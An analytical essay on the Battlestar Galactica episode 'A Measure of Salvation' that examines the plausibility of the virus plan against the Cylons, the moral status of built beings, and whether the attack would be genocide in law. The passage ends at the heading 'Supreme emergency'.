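# "A Measure of Salvation": Battlestar Galactica's debate over exterminating the Cylons

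## What is the plan to wipe out the Cylons, and could it have worked?

"A Measure of Salvation" is the seventh episode of the third season of *Battlestar Galactica*, an American science fiction series that Ronald D. Moore developed from a 1970s programme of the same name. Michael Angeli wrote the episode, Bill Eagles directed it, and the Sci-Fi Channel first showed it on 10 November 2006. In it, the last known survivors of humanity find a disease that might kill all the Cylons, the machine people who destroyed their worlds. The survivors' president orders the military to attack them with it, but one of her officers secretly prevents the attack.

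### The Cylons and the fleet

Humans built the first Cylons as servants. The Cylons rebelled, fought a war against their makers and withdrew under an armistice. About forty years later they returned and destroyed the Twelve Colonies, the planets where humanity lived, in a surprise nuclear attack that killed billions. The survivors travel in a fleet of mostly civilian ships protected by one old warship, the Galactica. Battlestar Wiki's *A Measure of Salvation* lists their number at the time of this episode as 41,420. Admiral William Adama commands the Galactica, and Laura Roslin is president.

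The newer Cylons have living bodies that look human. They come in a handful of models, each with many copies that have separate lives and memories. One copy, Sharon "Athena" Agathon, has changed sides. She is now an officer on the Galactica and the wife of a human officer, Karl "Helo" Agathon. They believe their daughter, Hera, is dead.

The Cylons' policy towards humans has also changed. In a commentary recorded with students at Cornell, which Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Torn* transcribes, Moore described the Cylons as a young society that first wanted to kill the humans, then wondered whether that had been a mistake, then tried to live with them by occupying them. The occupation lasted about four months on New Caprica, a planet where most of the humans had settled. The Cylons jailed and tortured people there, and the humans escaped shortly before this episode. Both sides are now looking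 for Earth, where a lost thirteenth tribe is supposed to have gone.

Killing one of the newer Cylons usually achieves little, because its mind passes into an empty duplicate body of the same model. The series calls this resurrection, or downloading. Cylons who fight far from home depend on a resurrection ship, an unarmed vessel full of spare bodies that receives the minds of the dead. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Resurrection*, a Cylon cannot decide to stay dead, and the crew of a resurrection ship cannot refuse a mind except by moving out of range. A Cylon who dies out of range cannot be resurrected.

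### From the infected ship to the failed attack

The story begins in the preceding episode, "Torn". Gaius Baltar, a human scientist living among the Cylons, gives them directions towards Earth to make himself useful. A basestar, one of their large warships, follows the directions to a nebula and takes aboard a beacon that the thirteenth tribe left some 3,000 years earlier. Something on the beacon makes the crew ill. The other Cylons abandon the ship, and the Galactica, following the same route, finds it.

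"A Measure of Salvation" opens with Lee "Apollo" Adama, the admiral's son, leading a boarding party that includes Athena onto a Cylon basestar. They find a few Cylons still alive in the control room and take them prisoner. The basestar destroys itself soon after they leave. Dr Cottle, the Galactica's physician, quarantines everyone and identifies a rat-borne virus to which humans became immune a couple of hundred years ago. Athena is also immune because of antibodies from her pregnancy with Hera. Cottle cannot cure the prisoners, but he can keep them alive with regular injections.

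A prisoner of the Simon model talks in return for treatment. He reveals that Baltar is helping the Cylons find Earth, and that nobody came back for the sick because the infection would have downloaded with them if they had died near a resurrection ship. Lee sees at once that the humans could spread the infection on purpose by killing the prisoners near such a ship. Helo calls the idea genocide, Lee replies that the Cylons are machines, and Roslin gives the order after Adama points out that only a president can authorise biological weapons.

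The Galactica jumps to a Cylon supply line. Small Cylon fighters spot it and go for help, and three basestars arrive with a resurrection ship. Adama orders the prisoners executed, but they are already dead when Lee reaches their cell. Helo had tampered with the air supply and suffocated them before the resurrection ship came. The Galactica recalls its fighters and escapes, and Adama lets the matter drop.

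Elsewhere the Cylons torture Baltar, whom they suspect of planning the infection. He endures it by imagining himself with a lover, a copy of the Number Six model whom only he can see. His interrogator, who does not know whom he is talking to, hears him cry out his love and belief and stops the torture.

### What has to go right

Lee's plan depends on four things happening in a row:

1. A resurrection ship comes within range of the Galactica.
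2. The crew kills the infected prisoners while it is there, so that their minds pass to the ship.
3. The disease, or something equally harmful, travels with those minds into the new bodies.
4. The infection spreads from that one ship to all other Cylons before they can isolate it or cure it.

The humans control only the killing. For everything after that they rely on what a sick prisoner has told them.

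The range of resurrection is the least of the plan's difficulties, though it bothered the critic at Jammer's Reviews. Boomer, another copy of Athena's model, had died aboard the Galactica with no Cylon ships nearby and still woken up in a new body. He asked why, if minds can travel that far, the warship had to go within shooting distance of the enemy. *On 33, and FTL Radio in Battlestar Galactica* lists possible explanations, including a Cylon ship that always shadows the fleet just beyond detection, a hidden relay inside the fleet, and a faster-than-light transmitter in every Cylon brain. The episode doesn't confirm any of them. Viewers who replied to Jammer reasonably answered that the crew didn't know where the nearest resurrection ship was and could only be sure of one by seeing it. Simon's story also implies that the range has a limit, since the Cylons condemned their sick by keeping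 resurrection ships away from them.

Why the Cylons bring such a ship to a battle is harder to explain. It has no weapons, and the humans had already destroyed one. In the Straight Dope message board thread *Battlestar Galactica 3.7*, a viewer asked why the Cylons would risk it, and Battlestar Wiki still lists the question as unanswered.

Jammer also wondered whether the prisoners' early death should have stopped the plan. In an earlier episode, "Downloaded", a Cylon killed in the aftermath of a bombing faces a wait of at least 36 hours for her new body. If minds can wait, the resurrection ship might have collected the prisoners' minds a few minutes late. Battlestar Wiki attributes the delay in "Downloaded" to a queue, since the bombing had killed many Cylons at once and they revive in the order in which they died. If so, the system already had her mind, and her case doesn't show whether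 a mind can wait when there is no resurrection ship in range.

### Can a virus travel with a mind?

Most viewers found this part of the plan hard to believe, though the virus itself is not so far-fetched. In *Cylon Killing Virus* (2006), a blogger noted that Cottle's "lymphocytic encephalitis" resembles a real rodent virus, lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which can infect humans and inflame the brain. The virus could conceivably even have survived on the beacon, since researchers have found a plant virus with its genetic material intact in very old ice. The blogger found it harder to believe that people scattered over twelve planets could all have evolved immunity within a few centuries, and could not see how a virus would be transferred with a mind to another ship.

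Simon explains that the pathogen has a "bio-electric feedback" component. Ian Berriman, reviewing the episode for the magazine *SFX*, thought this was even sillier once the plague turned out to be an old human disease. The closing scene makes the explanation less plausible still, because Cottle concludes that the beacon picked up the virus by accident, and Roslin suggests that somebody sneezed. The review *Promises, Promises (Torn / A Measure of Salvation Reviewed)* (2006) objected that a transmission between ships would hardly carry a pathogen unless someone had designed it to spread that way. A weapon built against Cylons might have such a feature, but a virus left by a sneeze 3,000 years ago would not.

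The best defence came from another viewer in the *Battlestar Galactica 3.7* thread, who cited Simon's line that the disease "corrupts how our brains manage our immune systems." A resurrected Cylon does not have to learn to walk again, so a download must carry the brain's instructions for running a body as well as its memories. If the disease has corrupted the instructions that govern the immune system, the new body will receive them and fall ill too, even if no virus is transferred. This explanation is ingenious and fits the dialogue better than the other suggestions, such as a virus that writes itself into its host's DNA, as HIV does.

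Faulty instructions would explain why a resurrected prisoner falls ill again, but not how that prisoner could infect Cylons who have never died, as the plan requires. The damage would have to pass through something the Cylons share. It might spread through the "datastream" that Moore's Cylons put their hands into to run their ships, or through the copy of memories that a download leaves behind for others of the same model to consult. But according to Battlestar Wiki, Cylons have to choose to consult those memories, and nobody in the episode mentions either route.

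Simon may also have been wrong. The capsule review at Galactica Station (2006) considers it more likely that the Cylons assumed the worst and the humans adopted their assumption. This is quite plausible. Moore says in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:A Measure of Salvation* that there had never been a Cylon disease before and that Cylons don't even catch colds. Cylons who had never been ill and expected to live forever might well abandon one ship over a tiny chance of losing everything. Their retreat shows that they feared infection by download, but it is weak evidence that such infection is possible, and the episode offers no other evidence.

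### From one ship to every Cylon

Jammer, Berriman and several viewers asked why the Cylons would not quarantine the resurrection ship, or blow it up, if the prisoners had died as planned and woken up sick. The Cylons had more than one such ship, and after the humans destroyed the earlier one, they moved another into its place. In this same story, they had also left a whole basestar to die in order to protect the rest. One viewer recalled that Simon spoke only of danger to the Cylon ships in the area, not to the whole race.

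Jammer asked why the resurrection ship would not detect a corrupted mind and break off the download, but that objection is much weaker if the ship's crew really cannot refuse a mind. Much later in the series, the humans also learn of a Resurrection Hub, a central station that coordinates all the resurrection ships, so there is a path from one ship to the others. But nobody on the Galactica knows about the Hub at this point, and a connection between the ships does not show that a disease could spread through it before anyone noticed that the new arrivals were ill.

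The Cylons might also have found a cure. Jammer asked whether they could manufacture Athena's antibodies, since she is immune. They were better placed to do so than he allowed because, according to Battlestar Wiki, they were holding Hera, the source of the immunity, although her parents did not know it. According to the same page, any Cylon who studied the plague would risk catching it. But Cottle found a way to keep infected Cylons alive almost at once, working in a ship's sickbay on a patient who wasn't human. The Cylons had engineered human bodies for themselves, so they could presumably do the same, unless the disease killed them first.

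The plan, then, might have crippled one group of Cylon ships, but it probably would not have wiped out the Cylons everywhere. The characters never discuss this. Lee presents the virus as the end of the Cylons, and even Helo, who has good reason to look for flaws in the plan, assumes it will work. Occuprice, a commenter at Jammer's Reviews, thought this certainty was unnecessary because an attack that might kill a whole people, and would at least kill many of them horribly, raises much the same questions.

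Berriman also objected that the humans have samples of the virus, so they could capture another Cylon, infect it and try again. This complaint is the hardest to answer, because Helo's sabotage killed only one set of prisoners and the episode doesn't explain why that should have ended the programme.

### How the writers arrived at the weapon

Moore's account of the writing explains some of these gaps. In his commentary on the episode, he says the writers worked out "Torn" and "A Measure of Salvation" together, starting with the image of an infected Cylon ship and no clear idea where it led. Someone then asked what would happen if the Galactica found the ship. If the Cylons had no defence against the virus, "wouldn't that be a biological weapon?" The writers liked the question enough to give it a whole episode. They also talked about an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which the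 crew considers using a virus against the Borg, a race of linked cyborgs.

Moore says that he hurried through the quarantine and Cottle's findings because he did not want a story about solving a crisis with medical technology. He also cut a scene in which the pilot Kara "Starbuck" Thrace uses the treatment to bargain with a dying prisoner, because it delayed Lee's discovery. Tubi's *Battlestar Galactica* synopsis still describes her making the offer. Emily St. James, in Slant Magazine's *Battlestar Galactica Recap*, complained that the episode barely explained what the virus did to the Cylons or why they suffered so much from it.

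The largest cut concerned the beacon. In the script, the boarding party wrapped it in a radiation blanket and took it back to the Galactica, where Cottle traced the virus to it. At the end of the battle, the ship's crew was to push it into space towards the Cylons, who would recognise what had killed their comrades and flee. The film crew shot at least part of this, but Moore decided that it made no sense for a fleet of warships to run from a beacon. Without that ending, the beacon would have stayed aboard the Galactica, and later episodes would have had to show people taking it apart and analysing its metal, which nobody had planned for. So the editors left it on the basestar, where the explosion destroyed it, and reused a shot from "Torn" to remind viewers where the disease had come from.

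As a result of the fix, Adama refuses Cottle's request to bring the beacon over because of the risk of infection, and the humans lose their best clue to Earth almost as soon as they find it. One viewer in the *Battlestar Galactica 3.7* thread was baffled when Adama spoke in the last scene of a beacon they had "abandoned", since no one had been seen taking possession of it. Moore shortened both the battle and the medical material because he wanted to show the argument over whether to use the weapon, which he said closely followed the one his writers had been having among themselves.

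## Is it wrong to exterminate beings that were built?

In the commentary transcribed by Battlestar Wiki, Moore recalls that some of the writers were sure the humans would use the virus. They pointed out that the Cylons had wiped out humanity's worlds and were still hunting the survivors, so the humans would "be fools not to." Others asked what repaying genocide with genocide would say about the humans, and whether they weren't meant to be better than that. Moore didn't think there was a clear answer, but he thought it depended at least partly on whether the Cylons are people.

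### Built, not born

Lee thinks they aren't. When Helo calls his plan genocide, he answers that the Cylons "were built, not born" and have no fathers, mothers, sons or daughters. His argument seems to be this:

1. Somebody built the Cylons, and they have no families.
2. Murder and genocide are crimes against beings who have a birth and a family.
3. Killing all the Cylons would therefore be neither.

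Helo replies, "I had a daughter. I held her in my arms." This moving answer shows that Lee is wrong about at least one Cylon, but it challenges only the first premise. Cylons can't have children with one another, and Hera is the only known child of a Cylon and a human. If a Cylon's right to live depended on having a child, Helo could object to killing his wife but not to killing the rest.

The second premise, which Lee leaves unspoken, is much easier to attack. Orphans have no living parents and many people have no children, but nobody thinks it is all right to kill them. If Lee replied that orphans once had parents, the same could be said of the Cylons, who call themselves the children of humanity. Jerold Abrams, in a chapter of Eberl's collection *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), compares this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future intelligent machines as our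 "mind children". Abrams argues that people who treat such machines as slaves can expect a revolt, and would do better to treat them as offspring.

Lee is judging the Cylons by their origin rather than by their capacities, meaning what they can feel, understand and do. If origin settles a being's moral status (whether its interests count for its own sake), then it makes no difference how much pain a Cylon feels, whom she loves or what she prays for. A person could also turn out never to have had moral status. Boomer served on the Galactica for two years believing that she was human. Later in the series, four more members of the fleet discover that they are Cylons, including Saul Tigh, the ship's second-in-command for most of the story and one of its fiercest Cylon-haters. The discovery changes nothing in Tigh's mind except what he knows about his past. It is very hard to believe that killing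 him would have been murder only if the news had been false.

### What the Cylons can do

In another chapter of Eberl's collection, Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey define a person as a being that can reason, have mental states such as beliefs and emotions, use language, form relationships with other persons, and be morally responsible because it could have acted otherwise. They conclude that the Cylons meet all of these criteria. They point out that the Cylons reason well enough to plan a breeding programme using captive women, and to calculate that public executions will frighten the people of New Caprica into submission. But most of the Cylons also come to regret the slaughter of humanity. Gina, a copy of Number Six whom the crew of another human warship has repeatedly assaulted, begs Baltar to kill her. Later in the third season, a lawyer asks a different Six whether her love hurts as much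 as his, and she says yes. Roslin, watching from another room, says, "I feel like part of our world just fell down."

Responsibility is the weakest part of the case that Cylons are persons. Arp and Mahaffey infer it largely from the Cylons' complex relationships, which don't show that a Cylon could have acted otherwise. Boomer shot Adama because of programming that she had tried to resist. But killing a being can be wrong even if it doesn't meet the whole definition. A creature that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. As a baby, Hera could not speak, reason about much or answer for her actions, and nobody would have concluded that this made it acceptable to kill her.

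Arp and Mahaffey also hold the Cylons accountable for billions of murders. This is awkward for anyone who shares Lee's view but also wants justice, because a machine in Lee's sense can't be guilty, however dangerous it is. Those who think the Cylons deserve to die for what they did have already accepted that they are persons.

Judging by capacities also means the answer may differ among Cylons. David Roden, also writing in Eberl's collection, notes that the humanoid models deliberately keep the metal soldiers, the Centurions, from becoming self-aware, and that the living fighter craft, the Raiders, are more like animals. The humanoid models might then have the same moral status as humans, the Raiders a status closer to that of dogs, and the Centurions perhaps very little. Lee's phrase "built, not born" applies equally to all three, which is one reason to distrust it.

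Later writers have drawn attention to the Cylons' religion and to their choices. *Building on the Vision* (2021), an article about the series' debts to Mormonism, argues that the Cylons' spiritual life weakens the distinction between human and machine that the crew tries to maintain by calling them "toasters". Moore seems to agree. In a remark quoted in Brock University's *Battlestar Galactica (2003)*, he describes the moment the Cylons became sentient as the moment "when they became people". A being that asks why it exists has some conception of its own life and can care whether that life continues, even if its worship doesn't prove that it has a soul.

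Seel (2011), in the undergraduate thesis *Robots Are People Too*, puts more weight on decisions. She argues that Cylons can choose who to be, though not what they are, and that Athena and Caprica Six (the Six who seduced Baltar before the attack) become people by acting on love even against the wishes of their own kind. This describes well how the series wins sympathy for them, but it is too strict a condition for having a right to live. Most humans never break with their people over anything, and we still consider them people.

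The existence of many copies might make one Cylon's death matter less, but it does not justify Lee's plan, which was meant to kill every copy except Athena. Amy Kind's chapter in Eberl's collection gives some support to the idea that copies lessen the loss. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories and character, whether or not the later person is strictly the same person. Athena has many of Boomer's memories, so if Boomer died for good, part of her would survive in Athena. This might comfort a Cylon if she alone faced death.

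### A machine that screams

Lee's point works better as a reason to distrust what Cylons appear to feel. Perhaps it doesn't matter in itself that somebody built them, but a machine designed to live among humans undetected would presumably cry out when struck, whether or not it felt pain.

The series had explored this idea in "Flesh and Bone", a first-season episode in which Starbuck tortures a captured Leoben, another humanoid model, because he says he has hidden a nuclear bomb in the fleet. In a 2008 discussion with fellow producer David Eick and three law professors, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, Moore said the episode began with the question of whether there is anything wrong with beating a machine. Adama tells Starbuck beforehand not to forget what Leoben is, and she has to keep reminding herself that he may be only "a really good software program" made to fool her. She can't keep doing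 so, and when Roslin has Leoben thrown out of an airlock at the end, Starbuck prays for him.

The network had the same trouble. According to Eick, the drafts led to the worst disagreement the producers ever had with it. The producers found themselves making Lee's argument to executives who had only read the script, protesting that Leoben wasn't a person, so no one should mind.

Starbuck's pity is not very strong evidence that Leoben has feelings, since people can feel sorry for puppets. But the idea that Cylon feelings are a trick fits badly with the rest of the series, in which Cylons love, quarrel and pray when no humans are around to fool. The sick prisoners, too, had been suffering on a ship that everyone else had abandoned. They also have living brains, similar enough to human brains that a human disease can inflame them and a human doctor can treat them. Anyone who doubts that such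 a brain can feel pain ought to explain why they don't have the same doubt about other humans.

The crew has seen less of the Cylons' private lives than viewers have, so they can be excused for being unsure what the Cylons feel, but that doesn't justify Lee's confidence. If there is even a moderate chance that the Cylons feel what they seem to feel, there is a moderate chance that his plan would be one of the worst things anyone has ever done.

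### Roslin's argument from survival

Roslin has an argument that doesn't depend on the Cylons being mere machines:

1. The Cylons have killed billions of humans and will pursue the rest, to Earth if necessary.
2. Only the destruction of the Cylons will end the danger.
3. If humanity dies out, its moral principles die with it, so scruples that lead to extinction protect nothing.
4. The president should therefore use the virus.

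There are good reasons to exterminate the Cylons. Jason Blahuta points out in his chapter of Eberl's collection that they ignored an unconditional surrender during their first attack. When they later tried living with humans, they imprisoned and tortured them. The fleet also can't expect to wear the Cylons down, because Cylons, unlike human pilots, usually come back after being killed, with more combat experience. A single lost battle could kill the 41,000 survivors and end any chance of descendants. A president who let this happen to keep her own conscience clear would have betrayed the people she was supposed to protect.

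Roslin doesn't claim exterminating the Cylons would be morally clean. When Adama warns her that posterity won't look kindly on genocide, she says that at least "there'll be someone alive to hate us for it." Blahuta compares her to the rulers Machiavelli advised, who must sometimes do what ordinary morality forbids to preserve a state.

The second premise is doubtful. Blahuta, who is otherwise sympathetic to Roslin, suggests that the humans could have loaded the virus into their weapons and warned the Cylons that they would use it if attacked. The Cylons might then have left the humans alone, or at least kept their resurrection ships away from battles and fought as mortals. The threat could easily have failed, but nobody in the episode proposes it, and a leader should look for alternatives before saying that extermination is the only option.

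Helo objects that the Cylons tried to live with humans on New Caprica. Roslin silences him by saying that he never set foot there, although Battlestar Wiki notes that a later episode shows him on the planet in flashbacks. She is right that the occupation was brutal, but it also shows that the Cylons can change their minds about whether humans should exist, which makes it harder to be certain that they will never do so again.

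The third premise is worse because it counts only humans. Moore presents it sympathetically in his commentary, saying that moral quandaries are pointless if nobody survives to argue about them. But if Lee's plan failed and the Cylons won, they would still argue about right and wrong, and many of them had already decided that destroying humanity was wrong. The claim that morality would vanish with the human race assumes that Cylons are not people, which is the point in dispute.

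The argument would also justify far too much. Admiral Cain, who commanded the other surviving warship, took what she needed from the civilian ships she met and abandoned most of the people on them, because she thought the war required it. Roslin considered Cain so dangerous that she urged Adama to have her assassinated. If a sincere fear of extinction permits extermination, it might also have permitted the Cylons' attack on humanity. In "Hero", the next episode, Adama comes to fear that by sending a stealth ship across the armistice line before the war, he convinced the Cylons that humans were about to attack and left them no choice but to strike first.

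Without the third premise, Roslin still has a serious case. People may kill to defend themselves, and a president owes more to her own citizens than to their attackers. But self-defence has limits, and it doesn't obviously allow the killing of every member of a people, including those who oppose the war. Roslin may sense this. In another part of the 2008 conversation, published in Solove, Hoffman and Desai's *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, Moore said that Roslin has to believe the Cylons are just machines in order to contemplate genocide. (The transcript's editors misidentify the episode he means as "Torn".) Her argument doesn't require that belief, but she may be unable to act on the argument without it.

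### The soul and the shield

Helo objects that the Cylons are a race of people. He says that Athena is a person who made a choice, and that there may be others like her. He also says that if the humans wiped out the Cylons, they would become no different from their enemy and lose part of their souls.

Calling the humans' plan "no different" from the Cylons' attack is an exaggeration, because the Cylons attacked worlds that were at peace with them, whereas the humans would be attacking an enemy that was still trying to kill them. But both acts aim at everyone of a certain kind, whatever any individual has done, and that is bad in either case.

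The remark about souls is more puzzling, because the harm it describes seems to fall on the killers. Adama's version has the same problem. He tells Roslin that genocide would leave a stain on their shield. Moore took the phrase from an interview with John Ford, who directed many westerns, about the treatment of American Indians. He liked it because it suggested a mark that a warrior could never wipe away.

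If the Cylons were no more than toasters, it is hard to see why exterminating them would leave a stain. One possible reason is that it would make people more callous. Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and torturing a lifelike machine might have the same effect. Torturing Leoben certainly affects Starbuck. But this is a weak objection when the survival of the human race is at stake, because most people would accept somewhat callous descendants if the alternative were having none.

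So the objection about souls depends on the one about persons. Exterminating the Cylons would damage the humans' character because it would wrong the Cylons, and that wrong would be much worse than the damage to the humans' character. Similarly, in Ford's remark, the treatment of the Indians stained the shield because of what it did to the Indians.

Adama can't quite bring himself to say that the Cylons are people. According to Moore in the 2008 interview, he had come to accept Athena as a person during the year he spent visiting her cell and confiding in her. If asked, though, he would probably say that she was different. If he extended the idea to the Cylons as a nation, he would have to question how the humans had fought the war and whether their cause was righteous. Talking about a stain lets him feel that the plan is wrong without saying whom it would wrong.

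He had once put the point more boldly, saying, "It's not enough to survive. One has to be worthy of surviving." That is a good principle for guiding one's own behavior but a terrible one for deciding who may live, because the Cylons had justified their attack partly by claiming that humanity was unworthy.

### Athena's oath

Athena has the most to lose, but she refuses to interfere. She asks Helo whether a Cylon keeps her word "even if it means she's the last Cylon left in the universe", and she wonders if a human being could do that. She reasons, roughly, that a person must keep her promises whatever the consequences, so her officer's oath to serve the fleet requires her to let the plan go ahead.

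In an early version of the story, Athena secretly shot the prisoners. Moore gave the sabotage to Helo instead because he didn't want her to betray the uniform she had just put on. In his commentary, he says that she proves to herself that she is a person by keeping her oath, and that on some level this makes her better than a human, though he concedes that one could dispute the ethics or the logic. Blahuta also approves of her choice. He thinks a soldier should raise her concerns but set her personal morality aside once she has her orders.

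This is a strange way to prove that one is a person, because a promise to serve doesn't normally oblige anyone to help destroy a people. In his chapter on Boomer in Eberl's collection, George Dunn draws on Kant's view that personhood lies in autonomy, the ability to act on ends that one can endorse for oneself. On this view, people betray their personhood when they hand their lives over to an outside authority. By that standard, refusing would have been better proof than obeying, which even the Centurions do because the other Cylons programmed them not to resist.

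Athena's obedience is impressive only because she could have disobeyed. She weighs a promise against the lives of everyone like her, which clearly shows the capacities that Lee says don't matter. Her position also seems unfair. Nobody doubts that Helo is a person, so he can break the rules without putting that status at risk. Athena has to keep earning the status he was born with, and here that means staying silent about the extermination of her own people.

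### "I, Borg"

The *Star Trek* episode that the writers discussed, "I, Borg", handles a similar plan differently. The crew of the starship Enterprise rescues an injured young member of the Borg, a linked race that absorbs other civilisations by force. Captain Picard intends to plant a destructive program in the prisoner's mind and send him home, so that it will spread through the Borg and destroy them. But the engineer befriends the prisoner and names him Hugh. Picard, whom the Borg once captured and made one of their own, tests Hugh by pretending to still be Borg and ordering him to help take over the ship. Hugh refuses and begins to speak of himself as "I", and Picard abandons the plan. Hugh then chooses to go back, to protect his new friends from pursuit, and Picard hopes that Hugh's sense of being an individual will spread instead.

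Moore says his characters debate the matter in starker terms and reach a quite different decision. Picard has less to fear in the short run than Roslin, since he has a whole civilisation behind him and she has a few dozen ships. But he also changes his mind because he has talked to Hugh, the being he meant to use as a weapon. Roslin and Lee speak to one prisoner, Simon, to get information from him. Athena, a Cylon they already know and have given a uniform, might have played Hugh's part, but they go ahead with the plan anyway.

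## Would it have been genocide in law, or a permissible act of war?

Helo calls the plan genocide, and within days of the broadcast lawyers were arguing online about whether it would meet the legal definition. They argued in the comments on *Genocide and Battlestar Galactica*, a November 2006 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Kevin Jon Heller, a regular contributor, almost certainly wrote the post, as one commenter thanks "Kevin" for it. The post concludes that if the virus had worked, the humans would have been guilty of genocide even though the Cylons were trying to do the same to them.

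### Does the plan fit the definition?

Heller used the definition of genocide in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. That definition, which repeats the one in the Genocide Convention of 1948, covers five acts when they are committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, wholly or partly, "as such": killing its members, seriously harming them, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group, preventing births within it and taking away its children.

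The killing is easy to establish, because the prisoners would have woken up in new bodies and then died of the disease, along with everyone they infected. Helo's sabotage might not clear Roslin and Adama, because the Genocide Convention also punishes attempted genocide and conspiracy, and Adama had already ordered the executions.

Heller thought the Cylons were a racial group, and perhaps a national or religious one too. He didn't think it mattered that some of them look human, since the Hutus of Rwanda regarded the Tutsis as a different race despite their physical similarity. But Hutus and Tutsis are all human, and John Knox, replying to the post, wondered whether the Cylons were "technically human at all".

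This is the most serious obstacle to a conviction. The people who drafted the Convention were thinking of human groups, and nobody thinks that exterminating a species of mosquito is genocide. But the definition doesn't contain the word "human", and the drafters left out beings like the Cylons because they knew of none. If the Cylons are persons, the reasons for having the law apply to them as well, even if Knox is right to doubt that the existing law protects them.

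Heller had no doubt about the specific intent, the aim of destroying the group. Roslin's motive is to save her own people, but she still intends to destroy the Cylons to do it, just as someone who poisons an uncle for his money still intends to kill him. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that judges can infer genocidal intent from events only if no other inference is reasonable, though the accused may have had other intentions as well. Judges would have to infer little about Roslin's intent, because she talks about the plan openly.

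She might also say that she was attacking enemies who happened to be Cylons, rather than Cylons "as such". This is hard to believe, because the virus would kill a Cylon who opposed the war as readily as one who fought in it, and Athena would survive only because she had once been pregnant.

### An enemy with no civilians

What fascinated Heller was a puzzle about the laws of war:

1. The laws of war allow an army to kill enemy combatants in battle, however many there are.
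2. All Cylons seem to be combatants.
3. The humans could therefore lawfully kill every Cylon in ordinary battles, as long as they didn't set out to destroy the Cylons as a group.
4. If they did set out to do so, the same deaths would be genocide.

The puzzle is less deep than it looks, because the laws of war require an army to accept surrenders and to spare prisoners and the wounded. An army that wants to win can stop when the enemy surrenders, but one that wants to exterminate the enemy would have to keep killing. The two armies would kill the same people only if every Cylon fought to the death.

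Lee's plan is also a poor example of what Opinio Juris calls "legitimate military action". It starts with killing sick prisoners and uses a biological weapon. Real-world law forbids both, so the plan would be illegal even if genocide were not a crime.

The International Court of Justice has had to consider how the law on genocide fits with the laws of war. Lizaveta Tarasevich's *Awful but Lawful?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes a 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia in which the court said that an act could be lawful in war and still break some other obligation. But when the court looked for genocidal intent, it also gave weight to the claim that attacks had done far more damage than military necessity justified. Obeying the laws of war is therefore relevant evidence, though not necessarily a complete defence. The court returned to the subject in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), where it found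 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya during military operations in 2017.

Adil Haque, another of Heller's commenters, proposed that the law define genocide as requiring an attack on a civilian population, as it already does for crimes against humanity. He thought it perverse to say that genocide is sometimes justified, but absurd to give a society made up entirely of soldiers the same protection as a community of civilians. No human society consists only of combatants, so lawmakers had never needed to add this requirement.

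The proposal is neat, but it would be dangerous in practice, because people who commit genocide often describe their victims as an enemy army. In Rwanda, extremists called Tutsi civilians accomplices of the rebels. The proposal would also stop the law of genocide from protecting the group itself, which is part of the law's purpose. Duck of Minerva's *Science Fiction, Popular Culture and the Concept of Genocide* (2009) criticises "I, Borg" because Picard's crew worry about using one prisoner as a weapon but hardly question the destruction of his whole people. The post treats genocide as a wrong to a group as well as to its members. This seems right, because killing every Cylon would also end their religion and prevent any future generations, even if all the dead had been armed.

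### Self-defence when everyone may die

Haque's other point, about self-defence, is better. Heller had rejected Roslin's appeal to self-defence on the ground that motive is irrelevant to genocide. Haque replies that people who plead self-defence usually admit they meant to kill and say they were justified, so proving intent doesn't refute their defence.

Roslin's plea would probably still fail. Under the Rome Statute, self-defence must be a reasonable and proportionate response to an imminent and unlawful use of force, and taking part in a defensive military operation is not enough by itself. That might cover killing the crew of an attacking basestar, but it would be very hard to extend to Cylons who had never come near the fleet, or to prisoners who needed regular injections to stay alive.

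A reader calling himself NomdeDroit thought the whole discussion was pointless. Nobody would let their civilisation die for fear of international law, he wrote, and no court could threaten them with anything worse than annihilation. His prediction is probably right, and Knox mostly agreed with it. But Knox also joked that humans who weren't sure their weapon would work ought to worry about an "Intergalactic Cylon Criminal Court". They had some reason to, since it was doubtful that the disease would spread. In any case, a law can fail to deter or punish people and still correctly describe what they did.

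The people of the fleet also still act as if law matters. Dalla-Pozza and Paige (2023), in *When Toasters Commit Genocide*, argue that both the government and the military keep as much of the old law as they can because it makes their authority legitimate. Roslin is president only because of a rule of succession. In an early episode, Lee promises rioting prisoners the election that the law requires, and says that if the law no longer counts, "you are not the President." Even in this episode, Adama is careful about who may authorise biological weapons. Rules about who can order an extermination don't settle whether anyone should. But leaders who rely on the law for their power can't easily say that it doesn't bind them.

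### Are all Cylons soldiers?

*Cylons and Justice in War*, a February 2007 essay from Lawyers, Guns & Money, is a second attempt to judge the humans' conduct, this time by the ethics of war. Like the first, it assumes that the Cylons have no civilians. It is probably by Robert Farley, whom the Washington Examiner's *The Case for the Cylons* (2009) credits with a later essay on the series. *Cylons and Justice in War* starts by saying that humans who condemn the Cylons for atrocities must avoid committing their own.

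He then argues that every Cylon is a legitimate target, except perhaps prisoners and the wounded, because every model seems able to fight. He also finds it plausible that all Cylons share the guilt for attacking the Colonies, since they decided to attack by consensus rather than through a small group of leaders.

But being able to fight doesn't make someone a combatant. Most adult humans can fire a gun, and an army may not bomb a reservist who is at home. *The nuclear taboo, Battlestar Galactica, and the real world* (Fey, Poppe and Rauch, 2016) points out that the Cylons who occupied Caprica rebuilt a city and planted gardens there, and refers to some Cylon structures as "potentially civilian".

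The argument about guilt also involves how the Cylons made decisions. In his interview with Solove and colleagues, Moore said that the Cylons began with a sort of democracy in which every vote was unanimous. The Cavil models objected to certain ideas early on but always gave in to the majority. By the time of New Caprica there was open dissent, and the Sharons and the Sixes had together persuaded most of the others to treat humans differently.

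The Cylons who destroyed the Colonies acted together, and giving in to a majority is a poor excuse for helping to kill billions of people. But Boomer can't have agreed to the attack, since she still thought she was human, and there may have been other sleeper agents like her. By the time Roslin gives her order, the Cylons are no longer unanimous. In the fourth season, as a review in Strange Horizons describes, they go to war with each other over how to treat their own soldiers and ships, and the rebels eventually join the human fleet. Roslin couldn't have known that she would need Cylon allies, but she already knew Athena, a Cylon who had sided with the humans.

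Even if every Cylon were guilty, it wouldn't follow that the humans could infect them all. The essay concludes that the humans could put Cylon prisoners on trial.

### Supreme emergency

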